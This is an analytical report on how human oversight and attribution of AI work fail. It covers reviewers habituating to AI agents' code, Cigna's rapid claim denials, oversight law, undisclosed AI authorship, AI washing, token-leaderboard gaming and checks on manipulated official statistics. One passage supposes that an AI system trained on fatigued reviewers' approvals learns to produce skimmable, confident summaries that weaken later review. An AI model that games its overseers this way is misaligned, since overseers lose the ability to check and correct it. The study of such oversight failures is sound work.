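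Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided the pooled reviews into tenths by experience. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. It rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. About half of the reviewers came to approve more often, and just over a quarter less often.

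One explanation is that the reviewers became habituated. Another is that the code improved and they rightly came to trust it. The four main AI agents in the study all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

They favour habituation for several reasons. The rise in approvals was more closely tied to each reviewer's experience than to the calendar date. The median size of submissions stayed about the same, so later ones were not obviously simpler. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to reduce their comments more.

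The evidence from comments is ambiguous, because better code would also need fewer comments. In the same projects, approval of human submissions fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI submissions rose. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become lenient in general, but the same pattern could appear if only the AI agents' code had improved.

The median wait for a reviewer's response also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think that submissions spent longer in a queue and that reviewers spent less time reading them, but their data do not separate queueing time from reading time. An overseer who used response time as evidence of careful review could therefore be misled.

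The approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers have become habituated or whether the code has earned their trust. Habituated reviewers would miss a growing share of faults, whereas reviewers who trust the code more because it improved need not be missing more faults than before. Records of later defects could help to distinguish the two cases.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Repeated approvals cause fatigue, passive monitoring makes it harder to keep track of what the system is doing, and delegation weakens the skills reviewers need to intervene. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat tired reviewers' approvals as evidence of success and train the system on them, the system may come to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next round of reviews less effective.

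This position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. It considers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent requires the user to authorise actions across a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Some of the evidence is also indirect, such as developers' own accounts of losing concentration and measurements of brain activity in people writing essays.

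### The PxDx case

Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the health insurer Cigna had found a very quick way to do these reviews. The disputed sign-offs affected hundreds of thousands of medical bills. Cigna says the software involved does not use AI, so the case bears on AI oversight only by analogy.

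Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which the company accepts it. Claims that do not match go to Cigna's doctors. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former doctor said fifty took about ten seconds. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

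If this account is right, the reviewers lacked time and information. Their incentives were poor too, because Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Lack of skill was probably not the main problem, since they were all doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025), the company said it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures.

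Part of Cigna's defence would hold even if the 1.2-second figure were accurate. If a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who spends ten minutes on the claim may reach the same answer. But the policy can be wrong for a particular patient. ProPublica describes a man whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal, but an outside doctor then reviewed the man's medical record and found that the test had been necessary. Few such errors are likely to be discovered, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

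In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed patients' claim that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits, but he let them proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and had broken California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that these two claims went forward because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. Bloomberg Government reported that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts because they could not disprove Cigna's assertion that it had not used PxDx on their insurance claims.

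Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), and two remain. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members. Both sides agreed, subject to the court's approval, that Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An earlier order set the trial over how Cigna's doctors reviewed these claims for 30 November 2027.

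### How the law can reward a nominal reviewer

A rule that requires a human decision gives companies a reason to get a human signature as cheaply as possible, and an official who signs without reading costs less than one who investigates. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar effect because it restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) expect the vast majority of AI deployments to fall outside the "solely" category, and they worry that the public may learn little about what the people involved actually do. They describe the same incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which has since been withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which encouraged companies to say there was a "human in the loop" without explaining further.

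Courts and regulators can close some of this gap by looking at what the human contributes. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office insists that human input be meaningful. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that automatically scores how likely people are to meet their payments. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan. It reasoned that companies could otherwise get around the article by dividing the process between them.

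By the same reasoning, a court might treat the benefits system's recommendation as the real decision if officials nearly always follow it. This is uncertain, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, while the agency's officials and software belong to one organisation. The approval rate would be poor evidence, since careful officials would accept nearly every recommendation from an accurate system. An agency that feared such a ruling could also lower its approval rate by logging trivial overrides.

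Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, not just a human presence. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, override or reverse them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. However, the article sets no minimum detection rate, and Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision.

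Article 14 will not be tested in practice for some time, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Whether to keep human review

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that the evidence suggested people cannot perform the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate, so agencies adopt them more readily and can avoid accountability for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could proceed.

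A numerical example illustrates Green's second objection. Officials who catch 13.6% of faults reduce the agency's faulty awards from 1,000 to 864 a year, which benefits 136 claimants. But if their presence reassures the agency enough that it buys a cheaper AI system that makes 1,157 errors a year, the officials would let about 1,000 through, as many as the better system would have produced with no review. An increase in the error rate from 1% to about 1.16% would therefore cancel the benefit of having the officials.

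Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that presents a system in the best possible light by mentioning a human. They trace part of the confusion to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, so a person in that loop can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" only means being informed. A company can use the phrase truthfully in the everyday sense while its customers assume that someone is in control.

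A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies found that combinations of people and AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding people made the results worse where the AI outperformed them, but the combination brought gains where it did not. Human review of every decision may therefore become harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as AI systems improve.

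Accuracy is not the only reason to keep people involved, though. Gaube and colleagues include judgements about justice and fairness among the tasks of oversight, and they describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against the risks of AI. They would judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of signatures does not measure. Human review can correct errors when the reviewer has the means to do so. The outside doctor who overturned Cigna's refusal, for example, had the patient's record and did not work for the company.

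Not every overseer has to read individual files. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many decisions and can lead to retraining or redesign. At the benefits agency, an official who reads refusals one at a time could find each plausible and approve them all, while an official who studies a month of them together might notice that the AI system rejects nearly everyone with irregular wages.

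## Crediting AI work to humans and human work to AI

When someone signs off on an AI system's decision without reviewing it, the signature credits that person with a decision the AI made. Figures on who does the work can contain the same error, or the reverse error when a company presents human work as AI's. Many of these errors involve no dishonesty, because people and AI systems often work on the same text or program and there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit.

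### One project, three AI shares

In a hypothetical software project with 10,000 lines of code, AI drafts 8,000 lines and people write the other 2,000. People then rewrite 2,000 of the AI's lines without changing the total length. They also make 15 of the project's 20 design decisions, such as what data to store and for how long.

| What one counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, by who drafted them | 8,000 / 10,000 | 80% |
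| Finished lines, by who last wrote them | (8,000 − 2,000) / 10,000 | 60% |
| Design decisions | 5 / 20 | 25% |

All three rules are defensible. A manager who wants to know how much typing AI saved would count drafts, and an engineer who has to maintain the program might care more about who wrote the finished lines. Counting design decisions comes closest to measuring human influence, but the 25% figure gives the colour of a button the same weight as the choice of whose data to store. If AI made the five most important decisions, people had much less than 75% of the influence.

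Like the benefits agency, the company could truthfully give investors one account and a regulator another. Changing the counting rule could also look like a change in the work. If the company counted drafts last year and finished lines this year, its AI share would fall by 20 percentage points even if its developers worked as before.

### AI writing under human names

Scientific publishing provides some of the best evidence on undisclosed AI work, because many journals require authors to disclose AI use and researchers can estimate actual use from the text. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had AI policies, nearly all requiring disclosure. AI use grew about as fast in journals with policies as in those without. In a sample of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, only 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI help with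 writing in their methods or acknowledgements. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but signs of AI use were then about 40 times as common as disclosures.

This does not mean that 39 out of 40 authors broke a rule. He and Bu could not distinguish polishing from text generation, and their search would have missed disclosures made in a cover letter or submission form, where a few journals require them. Many journals require disclosure when AI "edits" a text but not when it checks the grammar. In *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, Matsubara (2026) argues that the criteria remain unclear and adds that authors may fear a lower score if they disclose AI use. But some authors knowingly conceal it. In a *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, cited in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, 17% of mid-career researchers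 said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it.

Estimates of actual use depend on the method. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use words that language models favour. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Let β be the share of abstracts written with AI help, h the share of purely human abstracts that contain the word, and m the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. The observed share q is then a mixture of the two:

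q = (1 − β) × h + β × m, so β = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody can observe m directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so AI must have helped with at least (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%, of the abstracts. The true share is much higher if many AI-assisted abstracts do not contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore count papers that contain any word from a large set, because nearly every AI-assisted paper will contain at least one. By this method, 89% of full papers in December 2025 showed signs of AI assistance.

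In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share. Its main weakness is the assumption that human vocabulary would have followed the old trend. People may have picked up words from AI systems, or started to avoid words that make them sound like AI.

The 89% is also a generous count because it includes any paper with AI assistance anywhere in it. For random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. None of these figures distinguishes between AI contributing an idea and AI only correcting the author's English.

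Unlike word frequencies, detectors can classify individual texts. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran one on abstracts submitted to the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release (0.22%). In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts (23%), of which about 26 would be false alarms at the earlier error rate. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed AI use, although the publisher required disclosure, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

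A low rate of false alarms does not show how much AI text the detector misses. That matters most for "human-made" labels, which mislead readers whenever AI text passes as human. This detector also could not distinguish generation from translation or editing, and Holzwarth and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found various other detectors inaccurate. Some labels do not depend on detection. The "Human Authored" mark from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, relies on the author's declaration and allows minor uses of AI such as spell-checking. Its reliability therefore depends on whether authors declare their use of AI accurately.

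Disclosure is much more common at some computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosures in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 and 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. The 109 researchers they surveyed considered disclosure most necessary for research design and where human involvement was low, but in practice authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) finds a similar preference for disclosing harmless uses and suggests that some authors may be downplaying what AI did. Even where disclosure is common, it can therefore leave out the uses that matter most for human influence.

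Workers outside science have similar reasons to hide their AI use. In an Imperial College London survey of 2,000 British workers, 29% of Generation Z respondents used AI without their employer's knowledge, compared with 6% of baby boomers, according to CDR's *Nejdřív se báli říct „nevím“* (2026), a Czech news report. Among the young workers, 35% considered using AI a form of dishonesty.

News Ghana's headline *Quarter Of US Workers Hide AI Use At Work* overstates the result of the poll it covers. One in four of the 1,158 workers said they would not feel comfortable telling colleagues that they had used AI for a task. Some of them may have told colleagues anyway, and others may never have used AI.

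### Human work sold as AI

Some companies exaggerate what their AI does, a practice critics call AI washing. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Delphia, an investment adviser. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI-driven investing without having that capability, though nobody accused it of passing off human work as AI. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

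Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for drive-through orders. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had said the system eliminated human order-taking, although the vast majority of orders required human intervention. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors brought criminal charges against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases when overseas contractors were completing them by hand, and that the real automation rate was effectively zero. An indictment is not a finding of fact. The SEC's orders against Delphia and Presto do contain findings, but both companies agreed to them in settlements, so no trial tested the evidence.

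The best-known story of human work credited to AI appears to be wrong. In June 2025, after the start-up Builder.ai went bankrupt, International Business Times' *AI Startup Backed by Microsoft Revealed to Be 700 Indian Employees* reported that the company's AI assistant, Natasha, was hundreds of engineers in India who coded customers' requests by hand. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, repeated the claim, then corrected it in *The Pulse 137* after its writer spoke to former Builder.ai engineers. According to the correction, the company had built a code generator on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, by the same writer, calls the detail about the 700 engineers untrue.

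Former engineers may want to defend their work, but they could know whether the product existed. A company can also employ hundreds of programmers while using a code generator. The share of the work credited to each would then depend on a counting rule, as in the project above, and neither version of the story includes one.

These cases attracted attention because investors had put money into the companies. A worker who secretly uses AI defrauds no investors, so we can't tell from the enforcement record which error is more common.

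### Job cuts and their stated causes

Employers in New York State must give advance notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers that tick it must name the technology (National Law Review, 2026). More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs. None attributed layoffs to automation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026).

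Employers are more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of all cuts. The count for the same months of 2025 was 54,694.

The two sources cover different places and mostly different months, so they do not directly contradict each other. But chance is unlikely to explain New York's zero unless automation very rarely contributed to layoffs. If it contributed to 5% of layoffs, and all 160 companies answered accurately and independently, the probability that none of them ticked the box would be 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. If it contributed to only 1%, the probability would be about 1 in 5.

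Companies may therefore under-report, to avoid angering their staff or because they do not know what the question covers. Giella quotes the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb, who says that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

Employers can also overstate AI's role in job cuts. A company that cuts jobs because its sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. Challenger's count relies on the reasons employers give, so it would include these cuts. A rise in the count could mean that AI is replacing more workers, that AI has become a more acceptable excuse, or both.

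Even a candid employer may have no single answer to how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose falling demand alone would have led a company to cut 70 jobs, AI alone would have led it to cut 60, and the two together lead it to cut 100. AI then accounts for 30 cuts if the baseline includes the fall in demand, and 60 if it doesn't. In New York the company should tick the box, because automation contributed. A new California law, SB 951, covers layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation, so the company would have to decide whether 30 cuts out of 100 are substantial.

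SB 951 requires more detail than New York's form, including which job functions the employer will automate and with what type of technology. The notice must also say at the top that it is for a technology displacement, and the state will publish quarterly totals. These rules could produce better data, but they also give employers a stronger reason to name another cause. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date, while Giella gives July 2027.

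California has also announced a public tracker that uses unemployment insurance claims, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). The tracker could serve as a cross-check because it does not depend on employers' explanations, although someone still has to infer from a claim whether AI was the cause. A New York bill, still unsigned in late June 2026, would require companies to estimate how many positions they left unfilled because of AI. Layoff notices miss these positions because nobody is laid off when a vacancy goes unfilled.

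### Staff who inflate their AI use

Some workers hide their AI use, while others exaggerate it because their employers reward using AI. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees have been lying about how much AI has helped them. At Amazon and Meta, employees built leaderboards that ranked colleagues by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the pieces of text that an AI system reads or writes, each about three quarters of a word long.

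Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. The company told employees that token counts did not affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers were looking at them anyway. Some employees had AI agents carry out unnecessary tasks to climb the KiroRank leaderboard.

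Amazon then closed KiroRank, and accounts of the reason differ. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the leaderboard had begun with good intentions but had added costs as employees inflated their token use, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the *Financial Times*. Amazon told the newspaper that KiroRank had never been an official tool. Amazon officially announced that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, 404 Media reported. Several employees suspected that cheating and waste were the real reasons. Some admitted to cheating, including one who cheated after managers complained about the employee's low use of AI.

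These accounts are partly compatible, since a leaderboard can lead people both to try AI and to waste it. Amazon now measures "normalised deployments", which heise describes as how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This measure is harder to inflate with pointless tasks, but someone must decide which code is meaningful.

*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Meta's leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", covered about 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That averages about 700 million tokens per worker, or roughly 18 million words a day. An AI agent may read the same files many times during one task, so the total does not prove cheating. But no worker could have read more than a tiny part of that text, so the count measures what the machines did and shows little about how people used it.

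Meta's leaderboard came down after press coverage, but the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, still defended heavy use. He said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. This is a manager's impression of one engineer, so it isn't evidence about the average user. By July 2026 many companies were cutting back because costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026).

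The leaderboards produced the opposite error from undisclosed AI use. An observer who measured AI's role at Amazon by token counts would have overestimated how much useful work AI did there, and might have concluded that people were losing influence faster than they were.

### The laboratories' figures on themselves

AI developers also publish estimates of how much of their own work AI does. Google reports AI's share of its new code, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put at more than a quarter in October 2024. He specified that engineers reviewed and accepted this code. Anthropic reports AI's share of merged code, meaning code that has entered the company's shared codebase.

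Both are shares of code that a person or a system accepted, not shares of decisions, so a draft that a developer throws away should not count. If a developer rewrites half of an AI draft before accepting it, the AI share depends on whether the company credits AI with the whole draft or only the surviving lines. In the invented project, the AI share was 80% by the first method and 60% by the second.

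Line counts also exaggerate AI's contribution if AI tends to write longer code than people do for the same task, and understate it if AI's code tends to be shorter. Suppose a program has two equally useful functions, and a person writes one in 1,000 lines while AI writes the other in 3,000. AI has written 75% of the code but provided half of the program's usefulness.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index goes beyond lines of code to research and development work. This is closer to what matters for human influence, since choosing an experiment usually shapes the result more than typing its code. Rating this work also requires more judgement, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If they tend to give AI too much credit, collecting more ratings from them will not correct the error.

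Outsiders cannot check any of these figures without access to the companies' code, work records or ratings. An auditor with access could take a random sample of merged changes and recount it by drafts, finished lines and decisions. For the index, outside researchers could rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings. Google and Anthropic sell AI coding tools, so a high share is good advertising. This is a reason to check the figures, but it does not show that they are wrong.

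### Which way the errors point

Labour's share of GDP depends on who gets paid, so crediting work to the wrong party affects how people interpret the figure more than the figure itself. If an employee secretly has AI do half her job and keeps her salary, labour's share stays the same, and anyone who reads it as people's share of the work will overestimate how much people do. When employers conceal that automation contributed to layoffs, the lost wages still lower labour's share, but analysts are likely to underestimate AI's part in the decline.

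The separate AI share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues propose is more exposed to misattribution, because statisticians would have to decide how much of a company's income AI had earned. The share would be too high if companies sold human labour as AI, or if statisticians used AI spending as a guide and employees ran pointless AI tasks. Undisclosed AI use would make it too low. These errors come from different companies with different motives, so they would cancel out only by coincidence.

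Authorship indicators based on disclosure overstate the human share. Suppose AI helps to write 600 of 1,000 papers, but authors disclose this for only 15 of them. The indicator would show 985 papers written without AI, instead of the true 400. If authors later disclosed AI use for half of the 600, the indicator would fall to 700, even though nobody had changed how they write.

Indicators based on detection can also credit human work to AI. They may count a paper as AI-written when its author designed the study, wrote the argument and used AI only to correct her English. Anyone who took the 89% that Holzwarth and colleagues found as the share of papers in which AI had replaced the author would greatly underestimate human influence.

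## Government manipulation of official statistics and how outsiders detect it

Governments publish many of the figures that could reveal a loss of human influence, such as employment and labour's share of GDP, and have reasons to want them to look good. Economists have found several governments' statistics unreliable by comparing them with other records, such as supermarket prices, tax receipts and satellite images. None of these cases concerns AI, so they apply to indicators of human influence only by analogy.

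### Ways to bend a figure

A government can falsify a statistic, change its definition, delay or stop its publication, or put pressure on the people who produce it. Suppose 80,000 people in a workforce of 1,000,000 are unemployed, a rate of 8%. The government could falsify the count and report 60,000 unemployed, or 6%. It could instead stop counting 20,000 unemployed people on training courses as part of the workforce, which gives 60,000 / 980,000, or about 6.1%. It could also withhold the figure until after an election, or replace the chief statistician with someone more compliant.

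A government can manipulate statistics without falsifying any figures, by changing a definition, withholding data or dismissing statisticians. A new definition may be lawful and even an improvement, and outsiders can correct for it if the government keeps publishing the old series. Outsiders can easily notice a missing figure, but they have no official number to compare with other data. After a dismissal, every published number may still be accurate, but later figures may suffer if the remaining statisticians become reluctant to report bad news.

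### Greece's deficit and its chief statistician

In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government raised the estimate of that year's budget deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%. Later revisions raised it to 13.6% in April 2010 and 15.4% in November. The November figure came from Andreas Georgiou, who had become head of the Greek statistics authority, ELSTAT, that August. Part of the increase came from moving some public enterprises into the government's accounts, as EU rules required, so in this case reclassification made the figure more accurate.

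Georgiou has faced several criminal charges since 2011, according to The Economist's *The hounding of Greece’s former statistics chief is disturbing*. One was that he had inflated the deficit and so forced Greece to seek a bail-out, at an alleged cost of €171 billion. But Greece had agreed its first bail-out in May 2010, three months before he took office. The European Commission said in 2017 that it had full confidence in ELSTAT's data from 2010 onwards, Courthouse News reported.

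Courts acquitted Georgiou several times, but other courts annulled the acquittals. In 2017 he received a suspended two-year sentence for violation of duty, because he had sent the November 2010 deficit figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, without putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. Such a vote could have let the board choose a smaller deficit figure. Georgiou argued that the European Statistics Code of Practice made sending the figures his decision. The heads of the statistical institutes of Austria, Finland, France, Ireland and Italy agreed with him, according to Amstat News' *A Statistician's View*.

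The same year, a court convicted him of simple slander, which under Greek law can mean making true statements that damage someone's reputation. In May 2023, the Greek Supreme Court annulled a decision upholding that conviction, two months after the European Court of Human Rights had found his trial for violation of duty unfair (Amstat News, 2023). The Supreme Court later reopened the duty case and scheduled proceedings for 19 September 2025 (American Statistical Association, 2025), almost fifteen years after he had sent the figures.

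European institutions confirmed Georgiou's numbers but could not prevent his prosecutions. Another statistician choosing between two defensible estimates might remember his case and publish the lower one, and an outsider who checked that estimate would find nothing false in it.

### Argentina's prices online

In early 2007 the Argentine government intervened in the national statistics office, INDEC, and replaced staff who worked on the consumer price index. The official index then showed much lower inflation than shoppers experienced. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo 2013) measured the gap using prices collected between October 2007 and March 2011 from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries.

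The page for a tin of condensed milk, for example, contains code that marks the product, the brand and the price. A program can read thousands of these pages every day and record how each price changes. The economist then averages the changes, giving more weight to goods that households spend more on. If bread accounts for 60% of spending and rises by 10%, while milk accounts for 40% and rises by 20%, the index rises by 14%.

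To test whether supermarket websites were a reliable guide to inflation, Cavallo compared an online price index with the official one in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. According to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), both indexes showed inflation of 27.4% a year in Venezuela, and they differed by about one percentage point or less in the other three countries. In Argentina, the official rate averaged 8.5% a year and the online rate 20.1%. At those rates, goods that cost 100 pesos would cost 128 pesos after three years by the official index and 173 by the online one.

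The two indexes might also have differed because they used different formulas. The project's website, Inflación Verdadera (2017), describes food indexes that avoided this problem by applying INDEC's pre-intervention methods to prices from two large supermarkets in Buenos Aires. A supermarket index still leaves out rents and bus fares, which may rise more slowly than food, so part of the gap could come from this difference in coverage rather than from manipulation. But the gap was 11.6 points a year, about ten times the largest gap in the other four countries.

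An index that depends on one or two shops is also easy to distort. A government that knew which shops supplied the prices could press them to hold down their online prices. The Argentine government had the simpler option of ignoring the comparison. The manipulation lasted until 2015, and INDEC rebuilt its index only after a change of government.

### China's provincial growth and its tax receipts

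Chinese local governments collect the data behind the national accounts and are rewarded for meeting growth and investment targets. China's National Bureau of Statistics therefore adjusts their figures before calculating national GDP. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen et al., 2019) reports that these adjustments have averaged about 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. The gap between the local and national figures comes entirely from industrial output when GDP is calculated from production, and from investment when it is calculated from spending.

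A fixed discount works only while the exaggeration stays the same. If provinces overstate output by 5 billion yuan for every 100 billion and the bureau subtracts 5 billion, the national figure is right. If the overstatement grows to 10 billion and the bureau still subtracts 5 billion, the national figure is 5% too high. Chen and colleagues conclude that something like this happened after 2008, when local figures became less accurate and the bureau did not change its adjustment to match.

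"A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts" (2019) re-estimated the output of industrial, wholesale and retail firms from value-added tax, which a firm pays on the difference between its sales and its purchases. Tax records are harder to inflate than reported output because somebody has to pay the tax on an invented sale. In its simplest form, the calculation divides tax receipts by the effective tax rate. If a province collects 13 billion yuan at a rate of 13%, its firms have added 100 billion yuan of value. If it collects 13.65 billion the next year at the same rate, they have added 105 billion. If the province reports that value added rose from 100 billion to 110 billion, it has reported twice as much growth as its tax receipts support.

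By this method, growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than the official figure. When Chen and colleagues included construction firms, they estimated a gap of 1.8 points for 2010 to 2016. Over eight years, a gap of 1.7 points a year compounds to an economy about 12% smaller, which is the figure reported in Business Insider's *China's economy may not be as big as you were told*.

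Tax receipts also have weaknesses. If evasion rises or the government grants more exemptions, receipts grow more slowly than output, and accurate growth figures look inflated. Officials can also falsify revenue. According to Business Insider, officials in north-east China admitted in late 2015 that they had overstated it. Overstating revenue would make the output estimated from it too high, which would hide some of the exaggeration in GDP.

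Other checks use physical activity. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly trusted figures on power generation, rail freight and bank loans more than GDP, and The Economist combined the three into a "Keqiang index" in 2010 (Zhu, 2020). These are still Chinese figures, and they suit an economy based on heavy industry better than one based on software. *The China Cyclical Activity Tracker*, from the San Francisco Fed, includes other countries' reported exports to China, a series that the Chinese authorities do not produce. The bank cautions that this series has probably been less informative since about 2018 because of trade disputes.

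These methods can leave considerable uncertainty. China reported growth of 5.2% for the first three quarters of 2025, while *China's Economy*, by the consultancy Rhodium Group, put growth for the year below 3%. Gaps in China's published data make the disagreement harder to settle. According to *The problem with China's unreliable data* (2025), China is the only big economy that does not publish a quarterly breakdown of GDP into consumption, investment and net exports, and the IMF gave its national accounts a C on a scale from A to D in 2024.

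### Night lights and reported growth

Satellites offer a way to look for exaggeration across many countries at once, because economic growth tends to increase the light a country emits at night and governments would find that light hard to fake. An earlier study, *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, compared countries' reported growth with an estimate based on their lights. A difference between autocracies and democracies in such a comparison could also arise if autocracies extend electricity supplies at a different pace. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, therefore tests whether the same increase in light comes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies. In its basic form, his regression is:

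ln(GDP) = β × ln(lights) + γ × autocracy + δ × [autocracy × ln(lights)] + country effect + year effect + error

Here β is the elasticity, the percentage growth in GDP that accompanies 1% growth in light, in a country with an autocracy score of zero. δ measures how much this elasticity changes as the autocracy score rises. The country effects remove lasting differences between countries, such as how heavily motorways are lit, and the year effects remove changes common to all countries, such as a new satellite.

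If the elasticity of reported GDP to nighttime light is 0.3 in democracies and 0.405 in autocracies, 10% more light goes with about 3% more reported GDP in democracies and about 4.05% more in autocracies. The increase in autocracies is 35% larger, which matches Martinez's estimate that they overstate growth by about 35%, based on data from 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper, also titled *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, gives the example of a government that reports true growth of 2% as 2.7%.

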